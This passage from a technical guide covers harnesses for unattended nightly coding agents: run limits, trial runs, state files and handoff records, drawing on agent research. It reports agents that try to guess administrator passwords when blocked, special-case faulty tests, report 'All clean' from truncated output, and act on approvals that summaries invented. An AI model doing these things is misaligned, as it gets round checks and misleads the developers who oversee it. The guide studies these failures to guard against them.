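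Holloran says these controls stop an agent misled by a stranger's text, but not one taken over by an attacker, because every agent runs under the same user account and can read whatever that account can. For months, the machine was also logged in to GitHub as Holloran, the human reviewer, so an agent might have been able to approve its own work.

Tight limits can also lead agents to try to get around them. When Chen and colleagues gave agents obstacles that only a person could remove, 3.8% of runs included an unsafe request, such as guessing an administrator's password. The rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash was 18.0%. Every unsafe request came after the agent had seen enough to know it needed help. In a matched comparison, giving agents a tool for asking a person, with instructions for using it, cut the share of runs with unsafe requests from 3.89% to 0.68%. Shorter runs may explain part of the drop,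 but a developer who removes access should still tell the agent how to stop when it needs that access.

### Rules that end the run

Without a tool for asking a person, agents in the same experiment had enough evidence that they were stuck after about 7.5 steps on average, but then made another 39 tool calls. A third of the runs continued to the 80-step limit, and the tool reduced that share to 6.7%. It barely helped one of the smaller models, which rarely used it, so the run also needs limits that don't depend on the model's judgment.

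For the date library, the developer might start with these:

| Rule | Setting |
| --- | --- |
| Attempts | Four per file, 12 in total |
| Time | 90 minutes, from 02:07 to 03:37 |
| Spending | $8, with $1 reserved for the work report |
| Repeated failure | Stop after the same error three times in a row |
| Missing report | Alert the developer at 04:00 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if a later failure can reopen finished work, the maximum number of attempts is (*R* + 1) times the sum of the individual limits, where *R* is how often the whole run may reopen finished work. With three files, four attempts each and *R* = 2, the worst case is 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. *R* has to be a total for the run, because if each file had its own allowance, two files could keep reopening each other forever. A script can enforce the limit by starting each attempt as a new session, whereas telling the agent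 to count its own attempts doesn't guarantee that it will stop.

The time limit should be long enough for normal work but expire before the next run starts. Holloran found that Claude Code's default 10-minute wait was killing background agents before they could open pull requests. Holloran raised the limit to 90 minutes, which fits within the four-hour gap between the two closest runs. The killed runs had still exited with status zero, so the script now searches the error output for the relevant message.

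A spending limit of $8 per run caps 30 nightly runs at $240. Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of each run's budget so the agent can still write a handoff when it hits the limit. Otherwise the developer finds half-finished edits with no explanation.

To detect repeated failure, the harness should compare errors rather than commands. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents lost their connection to the working environment. Those running Kimi K2.5 then repeated an earlier command exactly in 79.3% of their calls, compared with 5.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which made just as many fruitless calls. A search for identical commands would catch Kimi's repeated failures but miss Haiku's. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) treats changing failures as a sign of progress, so an agent that goes from 14 failing tests to nine and then to four should continue.

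Stopping at the first error would be too strict. Ten runs in the experiment produced an empty result because of a fault that cleared after two failed calls. A limit of three identical errors is a reasonable starting point, but a slow or unreliable service may need more. Some errors, such as a missing password, justify stopping sooner because retrying won't fix them.

Limits of this kind control cost but give little indication of whether the work is right. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests agents on long sequences of changes to their own code, only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit. Most failing agents stopped early because they judged the work complete. When a limit does end a run, the script should record which one. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends having a named end state for each way a run can stop and never counting an error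 as success.

The alarm for a missing report covers runs that never start. It has to run on a different machine or service, because a computer that is switched off can't send an alert. As with Yuvanelis's job, a report is due even on nights with nothing to do. That job's false report arrived on time, so the alarm should also check that the report contains the run's date and the identifier of the latest commit.

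### Three trial runs

The first trial is an ordinary run that the developer watches. OpenAI advises testing the prompt manually before scheduling it, to see whether its scope is clear, the tools work and the changes are small enough to review. The trial is more realistic if it uses the scheduled run's launcher and permissions and the developer doesn't help. Whenever the developer wants to step in, the prompt or a limit needs changing. Afterward, the developer can compare every line of the agent's report with what happened on the screen. A correct report lists each file the agent attempted, the result of each condition in the criterion, the commit, any defaults chosen and any commands the harness refused.

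For the second trial, the developer confirms that every item in a test copy is done, marks them all as passed, and starts the run again. Agents often handle this badly. When Chen and colleagues tested agents on a reported bug that was already gone, the agent pointed this out and left the code unchanged in only 10.7% of 812 runs. Providing a tool for asking a person made almost no difference. The eight models tested are no longer the newest, but the trial is easy to repeat with any model. A correct report would say something like: "No open items. The old library appears in 0 of 40 files, and all 412 tests pass. I changed no files." The search and test results help the developer tell an agent that found nothing to do from one that never checked. The branch should have no new commits.

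The third trial uses a deliberately impossible task. In a test copy, the developer adds a test that expects an invoice date of March 1 where an existing test expects March 2 for the same input. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave a small model tasks with contradictory tests. When the prompt barred it from editing the tests and told it to say so if they could not all pass, the model reported the failure in all 12 runs. In other trials, larger models sometimes wrote code that recognized a faulty test and returned the answer that test expected. They disclosed this when asked for a final report but almost never otherwise, so the prompt should always ask for one.

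A correct report on the invoice task might be:

```
Item: invoice_dates.py
Status: blocked
Reason: two tests expect different dates (March 1 and March 2)
  for the same input. No correct version can pass both.
Done: converted the file and saved it on the branch.
Tests: 412 of 413 pass. I changed no tests.
Needed: a decision on which date is right.
Resume when: the two tests agree.
```

The agent's report fails the trial if it lists the item as passed, even if all 413 tests succeed. The developer should also check the changed files, because an agent could write this report after altering a test.

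One clean result shows that the setup can produce an honest failure, but it is little evidence of how often it will. If an agent cheated in 7% of such runs, a single trial would look clean 93% of the time, and ten in a row would all look clean about 48% of the time. The trials are better at exposing faults that recur every night, such as a missing permission or a prompt that leaves no way to report failure. Changing the prompt, model or permissions can introduce new faults, so the developer should repeat all three trials after each change.

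## What the state file records and how each run uses it

Once the three trials pass, the developer turns on the schedule. From then on, each run depends on what earlier runs wrote down.

### Summarizing a conversation or starting again from a file

Even a single session can outgrow the context window. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one coding model averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a set of software repair tasks. To handle this, the harness can summarize the older conversation in place, which developers call compaction, or start a new session from a written handoff.

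The text carried over can be much the same whether a session is compacted or a new one starts. For compaction, *RECAP* (2026) prompts the model to write "a handoff summary for another agent", covering progress, decisions, constraints, next steps and critical data. But after compaction the model still has the original task prompt and its latest step, while a fresh session has only its starting prompt and whatever it can read from disk.

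Compaction removes 90–99% of a conversation's tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and two summaries of the same conversation may keep different things. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) found a session in which an agent had worked out how to make a terminal program copy text cleanly but had not built anything when the harness compacted the conversation. Afterwards, the agent told its user that the program couldn't be made to copy text cleanly.

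The researchers restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction. With compaction switched off, the agent carried out its plan in all 15 runs. With the harness's usual summary, it did so in 13 of 35. Keeping the agent's visible messages word for word, plus a short line for each tool call, raised this to 24 of 35. When the researchers continued the session with a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and the usual summary, it followed the plan in none of 20 runs. Each of those summaries described the unfinished investigation as finished, with no solution found.

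This is one case, which the researchers picked because compaction had gone wrong in it, so it can't show how often summaries fail this way. Woolford also wrote the method that did best. But the summary had turned an open question into a settled answer, and a search for missing facts would overlook that kind of error.

In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models lost little or no accuracy on benchmarks when frequent compaction kept their contexts short. Woolford and Suzuki cite a study by Salle and colleagues in which compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, far more often than descriptions of what to build. A benchmark that scores only the finished code could easily miss a forgotten rule, which may be part of why compaction seems to do little harm on benchmarks.

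A fresh session loses everything that nobody wrote down, including approaches the agent tried and rejected. Anthropic also found that restarts made its harness more complex, slowed it down and increased its token use. But the handoff is an ordinary file that the developer can read and correct in the morning, while a summary inside a session is much harder to inspect.

Nightly runs are usually separate sessions, so the developer needs a handoff between them. Compaction can also remove details from the conversation during a long night, so the agent should update the state file after each item rather than from a summary at the end.

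The next run also has to be able to reach the file. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) notes that when a team of Claude Code agents finishes a session, the team's task list stays on the local disk and Claude Code never uploads it. A cloud run that starts from a fresh clone would not have that list, so the simplest place for a state file is the repository.

### Anthropic's design of November 2025

Anthropic published a widely copied handoff design in *Effective harnesses for long running agents*. The first session, which gets a different prompt from all the others, expands the developer's request into a list of features, starts a log called `claude-progress.txt`, writes a setup script called `init.sh`, and makes a first commit that shows which files it added. For the claude.ai clone, the first session listed more than 200 features and marked them all as failing, so that later sessions could see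 how much was missing from an application that already looked finished.

Each feature has a category, a description, a series of steps for testing it and a field called `passes`. An entry for the shop's website might look like this:

```json
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "A customer can cancel an order that has not shipped",
  "steps": [
    "Open an unshipped order",
    "Click Cancel and confirm",
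    "Reload the page and check that the order is still cancelled"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), of Anthropic's Applied AI team, describe what the agent does in each later session. It reads the progress record, runs the setup script and quickly tests the application to see whether it is broken before adding more code. It then picks exactly one feature that does not pass, builds it and tests it in a browser with an automation tool. If the feature works, the agent commits the code and changes `passes` to true. If any features remain, the harness starts another session.

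The feature list is in JSON, a text format of named fields that programs can read. Anthropic chose it over Markdown, which is lightly formatted text for people, because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file. This comes from the team's own experience with models that are now a year old. *Why not JSON for simple configuration files?* points out another advantage, which is that half a JSON file is not valid JSON, so a program notices if the end is missing. But the format doesn't prevent bad edits. An agent can change `false` to `true` without testing anything, and the file will still be valid. To prevent such edits, Anthropic relied on a warning in the prompt that "it is unacceptable to remove or edit tests".

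A field with only two values also fails to distinguish a feature that no session has tried from one that has failed five times, because `passes` is false for both. The sample file in Anthropic's documentation from October 2025 has three values: passing, failing and not started. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a short script that repeatedly picks a task, calls a fresh agent, runs the tests and marks the task as done, failed or blocked.

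Anthropic built its design for web applications and left open whether several specialized agents would do better than one.

### What newer models no longer need

Anthropic first removed the forced restarts, with Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, it also stopped giving the agent one feature at a time, and the agent worked coherently for more than two hours without that structure. According to Prabaker and Wilson, long feature lists also caused problems, because the first session could describe hundreds of features in such detail that later sessions had to carry out its design mistakes.

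By July 2026, instructions had become shorter too. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's built-in prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. A list of allowed statuses, such as pending, in progress and completed, already gives these models a good idea of how to use the field. Claude Code now also saves some memories automatically, which can help the agent but don't replace a list that the developer has approved.

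The files on disk survived all of these changes. Prabaker and Wilson still recommend a log with times and a description of the project, partly because summaries of a long session can drift. A more capable model also starts each night with no memory of the previous night.

In *StateHarness*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, running the fairly recent Claude Sonnet 5, a set of persistent records and compared it with unmodified Claude Code. On series of related bugs, the share fixed rose from 35.1% to 39.5% with the records. On series of refactoring tasks, which reorganize code without changing what it does, the share of series completed in full rose from 29.4% to 35.3%. The refactoring percentages are consistent with five and six series out of 17, so that gain may be a single series.

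The bug-fixing runs also broke more things that had worked before, with these regressions rising from 16 to 23. The system also searched for code that a change might affect, sent reminders and sometimes started a separate diagnostic session, so the improvements and regressions can't be attributed to the records alone.

### Four records and who may change them

A handoff often mixes several kinds of information. If the goal, progress and notes are all in one page of running text, an agent that updates the progress can also reword the goal. Osmani describes how a goal loses detail over many sessions as agents summarize earlier summaries of it. The remedy is to keep four separate records, each with its own rule for changes.

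| Record | What it contains | Who may change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | The task, its boundary and the condition for stopping | The developer |
| Item list | One entry per item, with its criterion and status | The developer sets the items and criteria. A run updates only the fields that record progress. |
| Log | Each attempt, result and decision, with its time | The agent and the launcher add entries. Nobody edits old ones. |
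| Version history | Every committed change to the code and the other records | The agent adds commits to its own branch. Nobody rewrites old commits. |

The goal can be part of the saved prompt, so every run receives the same words. Permissions belong only in the goal. Woolford and Suzuki cite Chu's finding that the summaries agents write for themselves can contain approvals that nothing in the earlier conversation supports, and that some of these false approvals led to unauthorized actions. If the next run reads in the log that the developer allowed changes to the tests, it should not act on that entry unless the goal contains the same permission.

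Strictly speaking, the state file is the item list, and JSON suits it because a program has to read it. The log can be plain text. Anthropic likewise recommends structured data for statuses, free text for notes and Git for the history. If the log is a separate file, the boundary in the prompt must allow the agent to add to it. When a decision changes, the agent adds a new entry that names the old one, so a reader can see both.

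This log is the agent's own account and can be wrong. The harness's action log is better evidence, but it is far too long for the next run to read. A good entry in the agent's log records what a later attempt needs. In *StateHarness*, one record lists approaches that have repeatedly failed and marks whether a later attempt may use each one, must verify it first or should avoid it.

Rules that outlast the task belong in a fifth place, such as the `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` file that agents read in every session. Course slides from UT Austin distinguish a plan or handoff, which expires with its task, from the project's rules, which remain. A finished migration's state file can go into an archive, but a rule like "never edit the tests to make them pass" should still apply to the next job.

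### One entry and its permitted changes

Take the date library migration again, cut down to 12 files. The launcher allows three items a night and one attempt at each. After two nights, the entry for a file that reads old orders looks like this:

```json
{
  "id": "item-03",
  "file": "order_archive.py",
  "criterion": "File exists and does not use the old library; at least 412 tests run, all pass, none skipped; tests/ unchanged",
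  "status": "attempted",
  "attempts": 2,
  "attempt_limit": 3,
  "last_error": "test_saved_orders: expected 2021-01-03, got 2021-01-10",
  "evidence": "log, 2026-12-02, item-03, attempt 2",
  "code_version": "8c41f0e"
}
```

The code version is the short identifier of the commit the check ran on. Without it, "412 tests passed" could refer to code that has since changed. For a failed attempt, it identifies the edit that didn't work, so the developer or a later run can look at it. For an item that has passed, the evidence would be the result of each part of the criterion, for example "old library: 0 matches; 412 tests passed, 0 skipped; tests/ unchanged".

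An item can have one of four statuses. "Open" means that no run has tried it, and "attempted" means that a run has tried it without a recorded pass. "Passed" means that it met its criterion in a recorded check, and "blocked" means that it can't proceed without a person. A run may change the status only in these ways:

| Change | When it is allowed | What the run or developer must record |
| --- | --- | --- |
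| Open to attempted | A run is about to start on the item | The attempt number and the starting commit |
| Attempted, with a higher count | A run is about to try again | The new attempt number; afterwards, the exact error and the commit that failed |
| Attempted to passed | Every part of the criterion held in one check | The results and the commit the check ran on |
| Open or attempted to blocked | The item has used up its attempts, or only a person can decide something | The file or error that shows the obstacle, what the run needs, and when work can resume |
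| Blocked to attempted, or to open if no run has tried it | The developer has removed the obstacle | The developer's answer and, if needed, a higher attempt limit |
| Passed to attempted | A later check shows that the item no longer meets its criterion | The failing check and its commit |

No item goes straight from open to passed. Even if the work is already done, the run records an attempt, runs the check and saves the result. This takes a minute or two and prevents the agent from marking an item as passed based only on its impression of the code.

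The agent may lower a status on its own, because a mistake there only causes a repeated check. A change to "passed" should come from a script that runs the check and writes the result, since a wrong pass removes the item from every later run. On a machine the developer controls, the launcher can run this script after the agent exits. In a cloud task, the agent may have to run a script from the repository itself, and it could then also edit the file directly. Only the developer may unblock an item, change a criterion or delete an entry.

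### The routine at the start and end of a run

The start of a run establishes where the project stands before the agent touches it:

1. Read the goal, the item list and the log entries for items that have not passed.
2. Run the full test suite before editing anything. If it fails, report this and stop, because tonight's run can't have caused the failure.
3. Pick the first item that is neither passed nor blocked and still has attempts left.
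4. Change its status to attempted and raise its count. Then commit and push the state file.

The agent records the attempt before it starts the edit because a run can end without warning. If it recorded attempts only afterwards, and the time limit stopped it halfway through the edit, there would be no trace of the attempt. It also pushes the record because a temporary cloud machine's files disappear with the machine.

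After each attempt, the run does the following:

1. Commit the edited code and run the check on that commit.
2. If the check passes, record the results and the commit's identifier. If it fails, record the error and undo the edit with a further commit.
3. Add an entry to the log, commit the state file and the log, and push.

Undoing a failed edit protects the later items that night. Their criterion requires the full test suite to pass, so one broken file left in place would make them all fail. The undone edit stays in the version history. The state file needs a separate commit because a file can't contain the identifier of the commit it belongs to, which Git calculates from the commit's contents.

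When no items remain or a limit ends the run, the agent writes the work report from the state file. The report should list the same items, statuses and commits as the file. If the time limit has stopped the agent, the launcher can produce a basic report from the file.

### Twelve items over four nights

In the 12-file example, the run always takes the lowest-numbered item that is neither passed nor blocked. The developer merges the pull request each morning, so every run starts from the latest state file. Eleven of the files are easy. The third, `order_archive.py`, reads dates that the old library saved in a format of its own. The table gives each item's status after each night, with its number of attempts in brackets:

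| Items | Night 1 | Night 2 | Night 3 | Night 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | passed (1) | passed (1) | passed (1) | passed (1) |
| 3 | attempted (1) | attempted (2) | blocked (3) | blocked (3) |
| 4 and 5 | open (0) | passed (1) | passed (1) | passed (1) |
| 6 and 7 | open (0) | open (0) | passed (1) | passed (1) |
| 8, 9 and 10 | open (0) | open (0) | open (0) | passed (1) |
| 11 and 12 | open (0) | open (0) | open (0) | open (0) |
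| Total passed | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

Item 3 takes one of the three places on each of the first three nights. Its entries in the log show why it failed:

```
2026-12-01 02:48  item-03  attempt 1  failed
  Tried: the new library's standard reader.
  Error: test_saved_orders: cannot read "2020w53d7"

2026-12-02 02:19  item-03  attempt 2  failed
  Tried: a small custom reader for the old format.
  Error: test_saved_orders: expected 2021-01-03, got 2021-01-10

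2026-12-03 02:21  item-03  attempt 3  failed, now blocked
  Tried: the custom reader with a corrected week count.
  Error: test_saved_orders: expected 2016-01-03, got 2016-01-10
  Needed: may someone convert the saved dates to a standard format?
  Resume when: the developer has answered.
```

The second attempt doesn't repeat the first, because the agent can read what failed. By the third attempt, the log contains a question that only the developer should answer, because converting the dates would alter stored data. Suppose the developer converts them on the morning after night 4, changes item 3 from blocked to attempted, and raises its limit to six. The fifth run can then take items 3, 11 and 12 and perhaps finish the job.

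If the runs record passes but not attempts, item 3 still counts as open after it fails, so every run picks it up again. The first three nights produce the same passes as before. On night 4, the run tries item 3 for the fourth time and has room for only items 8 and 9, so the total is eight passes instead of nine. The other easy files are finished by night 6. From night 7 on, each run tries item 3, fails and stops. After 30 nights, the runs have tried the file 30 times, quite possibly by the same method, and the state file has never shown the developer that item 3 needs a decision. The job that Yuvanelis described had the same gap, and it opened twelve sessions in one night.

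One stuck file takes up a third of each night's work. If the first three files were all like item 3 and the state file didn't record attempts, they would fill all three places every night, and the run would never reach the fourth file. If it did record attempts, all three would be marked blocked after night 3, and the run could work through the nine easy files on nights 4 to 6.

Taking open items before attempted ones would get through the easy files sooner. The run tries item 3 once on night 1 and then leaves it until the others are done, so eleven items have passed after night 4. But the second and third attempts at item 3 fall on nights 5 and 6, so the developer sees the question three days later than they otherwise would. That order suits independent files like these. If later items depend on the difficult one, the run should try it early, so that the developer can answer before the other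 work has to wait.

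## How state files become wrong and how to keep them correct

In the 12-file example, every entry in the state file was correct. In practice, an entry can be false from the start, go out of date, or be applied to work it never covered. A crash or an overlapping run can also corrupt it. The next session has no memory to check the entry against, so it will usually act on it.

| Error | Example in the date library job | Effect on the next run |
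| --- | --- | --- |
| False when written | A run marks item 5 as passed after a test command that ran no tests | The run skips item 5, and so do all later runs |
| Stale | Item 5 passed, but a colleague's change later brought the old library back | The run skips item 5 although it needs work |
| Outside its scope | The developer allowed changes to saved dates in the order archive, and the agent applies this to invoices | The run changes data that nobody agreed to change |
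| Damaged | Two runs save the file, one of them from an older copy | The run repeats finished work, or trusts a pass that a later check had withdrawn |

### False and outdated records

An agent can write a false record without inventing anything. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes in code, and cut the output down to one line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent then reported "All clean", but that line shows only that the linter finished, not that it found no errors.

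A test command can mislead in the same way. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, planted bugs in real projects whose instruction files contained an outdated line. In one project, the line gave a test command for a folder that had since moved. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs on that project with the outdated line, its first check of the fix ran no tests. The test program returned an error, but the agent had passed its output through `tail`, which keeps only the last lines. The shell therefore reported the exit status of `tail`, which was zero, the code for success.

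All 40 runs went on to fix the bug, but a nightly run that records a pass based on the exit status alone could stop before doing so, leaving a false entry in the state file. The date library job guards against this by requiring at least 412 tests, so the script that records a pass must check the number of tests as well as the exit status. In Bash, `set -o pipefail` also stops a later command in a pipeline from hiding an earlier failure.

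It also helps to separate results from opinions. The handoff format in *Handoff Debt* (2026) has one part for facts the software recorded, such as the changed files and the latest test result, and another for the previous agent's notes on what it understood and what to try next. A later run can then rely on the test result without accepting the earlier agent's explanation of it.

Mehtiyev and colleagues mainly studied the outdated line itself. Agents used the old test folder in 78 of 80 runs. In a second project, they followed an outdated procedure to the wrong folder in 55 of 80 runs. In a third, they never used an outdated file location in 84 runs, because no task needed that file. An outdated record therefore does the most harm when all the work depends on it, and in a nightly job every item depends on the test command.

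The agents nearly always worked around the problem, but they mentioned it in only 21 of 133 final reports. None of the 732 runs in the study corrected the instruction file. The agents weren't disobeying, since the prompt had asked only for a bug fix, but the wrong line would still be there for the next session. A nightly prompt can ask the agent to list any record or instruction it found to be wrong, so that the developer can correct it in the morning.

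Deleting the outdated test command worked less well than correcting it. Sonnet made a median of about 5.8 tool calls per task with the correct command and 7.8 with the outdated one. It also made 7.8 with no command, because it had to work out how to run the tests.

A record can also be true and current but apply to something else. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists scope and authority among six properties that determine whether a stored record is safe to act on. It reviews 435 works and finds that they focus more on collecting and retrieving records than on controlling or repairing them. A simple precaution is to write each decision in the state file with its limits. "The saved dates in `order_archive.py` may be converted" is much harder to misapply than "Date conversion approved".

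### StateWise: checking the records behind an action

In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong records in 100 coding sessions from a public collection of real users' work. A language model searched for cases in which an agent acted on earlier information despite evidence against it, with a visible consequence. It proposed 60 cases, and 40 remained after a check of the cited messages and their order, which the researchers call candidates. The audit can't show what the agent would have done with a correct record, and it mainly covers one family of agents.

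To test that question directly, they needed a way to tell which records matter to an action. They call a record *decision-critical* if removing or changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the action the agent proposes. In symbols, a record *r* is decision-critical when

*P*(*T*, *I*ᵣ(*S*)) ≠ *P*(*T*, *S*)

Here *T* is the task, *S* is the set of records the agent has retrieved, and *I*ᵣ(*S*) is that set with only record *r* removed or changed. *P* is the planner, the model that turns a task and its records into a proposed action. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so one changed proposal suggests but doesn't prove that the record matters.

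A decision-critical record may be correct. Peng and colleagues blame a record for a failure only if the record was wrong or didn't apply, a correct version would have changed the agent's action, and the outcome was incorrect or unsafe.

In their own example, a stored record has the main branch as unprotected, so the agent proposes a force push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. The branch is in fact protected. StateWise handles the proposal as follows:

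1. It pauses the action and collects the records connected to it, such as those about the branch, the repository and the rules for pushing.
2. It removes or changes one record at a time and has the agent plan again. With the branch marked as protected, the agent no longer proposes a force push, so this record is decision-critical. If the test is inconclusive but the record is closely tied to a risky action, StateWise keeps it for checking.
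3. It checks each of these records. It first looks at the record's age, source and scope, and at any conflicting evidence. If a program can observe the fact, it runs a read-only check, here of the branch's actual settings. If only the developer knows the answer, it asks. Each record ends up as valid, defective or unresolved.
4. It saves the correction for the branch the evidence covers, and keeps the old value and the evidence with it.
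5. It has the agent plan again from the corrected records. The agent now proposes a pull request, and a separate check compares that action with the records, the safety rules and the permissions. If a record the action depends on is still unresolved, the agent stops.

The researchers tested the system on 150 coding tasks, 25 of which called for the agent to stop rather than act. The main model was GPT-5.6 Sol.

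| Records given to the agent | Correct and safe outcomes | Cases with an unsafe action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| One record wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| The wrong record removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| One record wrong, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0.0% |

One wrong record cut the success rate by more than half. Removing it prevented most of the unsafe actions but recovered little of the lost work, which fits what Mehtiyev and colleagues found when they deleted the outdated line. StateWise did better with a wrong record than the ordinary agent did with correct records, so its procedure must also help with problems other than the planted error.

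A general reminder to check the project's current state was much less effective. In a separate comparison, agents given such a reminder made a fresh check in 105 of 150 cases and got 42.0% right, while StateWise scored 88.7%.

After finding a doubtful record, an agent also needs to check it and save the correction. When either step was removed, StateWise completed none of the tasks that required an action. It was still cautious, but it had no corrected record to work from.

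The test most like a series of nightly runs used 32 sequences of four tasks. Between tasks, the researchers cleared the conversation and the working files and kept only the stored records. All three later tasks succeeded in 90.6% of sequences with StateWise, but in no sequences when the wrong record stayed in place.

These results come from favorable conditions. Each case had a single planted error, a simulated developer answered the questions, and someone had described in advance which facts each kind of action depends on and how to check them. Two wrong records that support the same action could be harder to catch, because changing either one alone might not change the proposal. An unattended run also has no developer to ask, so an unresolved record has to block the item.

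A developer can use the main idea without adopting the system. Before any step that is hard to undo, the prompt or a script can require the agent to name the records the step relies on and check each one against the live project.

### LongHorizon-Harness: keeping unchecked claims out

StateWise corrects a record when an action is about to depend on it. LongHorizon-Harness, which Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, built at Alibaba, tries to keep false records out of the file to begin with. It divides the work among three sessions, which can all use the same model:

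- The manager keeps the record of the task and picks the next piece of work, with its acceptance criteria. It has no access to the files or applications.
- The executor does that piece of work in a new session and writes a report.
- The auditor starts in another new session, reads the executor's report and inspects the actual files, programs or screens. It may look but not change anything.

The executor's claim alone never changes a record. The manager marks a record as completed only when a clean audit supports it. Otherwise the record is pending, blocked or "untrusted", a status that lets the manager keep a doubtful result without counting it as done. The harness also checks the files for changes during the audit. If the auditor alters any of them, the manager can't use its report to mark a record as completed.

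Ma and colleagues compared ordinary Claude Code with Claude Code running inside their harness, using the model Qwen 3.7-Plus for both. With the harness, the pass rate rose from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that mix desktop applications with the command line, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

We don't know how much of this gain came from the auditor, because the experiments included no version without one. The manager's planning and the executor's new sessions could account for part of it. The auditor used 19.4% of the harness's tokens on WeaveBench and 38.1% on Terminal-Bench, but these figures don't measure how much it helped.

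In individual cases, an auditor did catch false records. In one, the agent had to save a screenshot of the Gantt chart view but saved a different view under the right file name. The auditor rejected the file, which would have passed a check that only confirmed it existed, and the manager assigned a new task to capture the correct view.

An auditor can also confirm a mistake. If the manager has misunderstood the task, the auditor tests the work against the wrong criteria, which Ma and colleagues describe as a source of confidently verified wrong answers. They also warn that the auditor may confirm an outdated state when new information from the user does not replace older evidence. Scores fell in some categories, including mathematics and data science, although these had few tasks. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add that the design is less suited to work where progress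 consists of uncertain conclusions, such as diagnosing a fault, because there may be no finished result to inspect.

Their own system checks each update for contradictions before saving it. A short script can check a state file in the same way, rejecting any pass recorded without evidence and any attempt count above the limit.

### StateHarness: better records, more regressions

The persistent records of StateHarness, described in the previous section, produced a more mixed result. Zou and colleagues also ran LongHorizon-Harness in the same bug-fixing test, which had 37 series of related bugs. "Leftover problems" in the table is their count of outdated callers, documentation and records, plus remaining regressions.

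| System | Bugs fixed | Regressions | Leftover problems | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 35.1% | 16 | 60 | 300 seconds |
| StateHarness | 39.5% | 23 | 43 | 383 seconds |
| LongHorizon-Harness | 32.5% | 47 | 69 | 2,214 seconds |

LongHorizon-Harness did worse here than Claude Code alone and took seven times as long. These figures come from the developers of a competing system, but they are a good reason not to assume that an auditor always helps. Each system worked through a whole series in one request, so none had to hand over records from one night to the next.

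In one series, StateHarness had kept an earlier result for a group of related tests. The agent reran them after a new repair, found that one now failed, and narrowed the repair. Claude Code made a similar repair, ran only the tests for that bug, and left ten regressions. In a different task, the agent recorded that its program had missed a compression target and needed more work, but stopped anyway. StateHarness checks the format of its records and protects old entries from deletion, but it doesn't check whether an entry is true or force the agent to act on it.

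As regressions become more common, more of the passes recorded in a state file may be stale. To detect a stale pass, the next run needs a record of which version of the code passed.

### Tying a pass to a version of the code

An item that passed at commit `8c41f0e` has passed for that code only. The next run can list everything that has changed since with one command:

```
git diff --name-only 8c41f0e HEAD
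```

If the list contains only the state file and the log, the code that passed has not changed. Otherwise, the item needs a retest. Retesting is quick in the date library job because the run already starts with the full test suite, and a text search for the old library across all 12 files takes seconds.

Other jobs can't retest everything each night. If a web application has 200 features, each with a three-minute browser test, a full retest takes ten hours. If the state file lists the source files each feature depends on, and last night's changes affect 12 features, retesting only those takes 36 minutes. Such lists are never complete, so running all 200 tests every week or two is still worthwhile. The full run also catches recorded passes that are no longer valid because something outside the repository changed, such as the version of a library. A feature also needs retesting when its criterion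 changes, because the old pass met a different condition.

The state file can't contain the identifier of the commit that saves it, so the run commits the code first and the state file afterwards. The identifier depends on the file's contents, so writing it into the file would change the identifier.

The entry records the code commit that the check ran on, and anyone can later confirm that the next commit changed only the records.

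Merging can break this link if GitHub "squashes" the pull request, which combines its commits into a new one with a new identifier. Once the old branch is deleted, a fresh clone may not contain `8c41f0e`, and the comparison then fails. The developer can turn squashing off for these pull requests, or the run can record an identifier for the contents of the code folder instead. For a folder called `src`, the command `git rev-parse HEAD:src` prints this identifier. Git calculates it from the files in that folder alone, so it stays the same in any commit where those files are the same. Tests in a different folder need their own identifier.

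### Preventing overlapping runs

Suppose someone starts a second run by hand while the nightly run is still working, and both have read items 8 and 9 in the state file as open. The nightly run marks item 8 as passed. The second run then finishes item 9 and saves the whole file from its older copy, in which item 8 is still open. This erases the nightly run's result, so a later run will repeat the work. The damage is worse if the nightly run had withdrawn a false pass, because the older copy would restore the false pass.

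A lock prevents this by letting only one run use the file at a time. The launcher takes the lock before the agent reads the state file and releases it after the last save. Checking for the lock and creating it have to be a single operation, because otherwise two runs can both find no lock and both proceed. Course material from UT Austin uses `mkdir`, which creates a folder but fails if the folder already exists. The material also gives each agent its own worktree.

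Agents shouldn't manage the lock on a shared state file themselves. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an experiment at Cursor, a coding tool company, in which agents shared one task file. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

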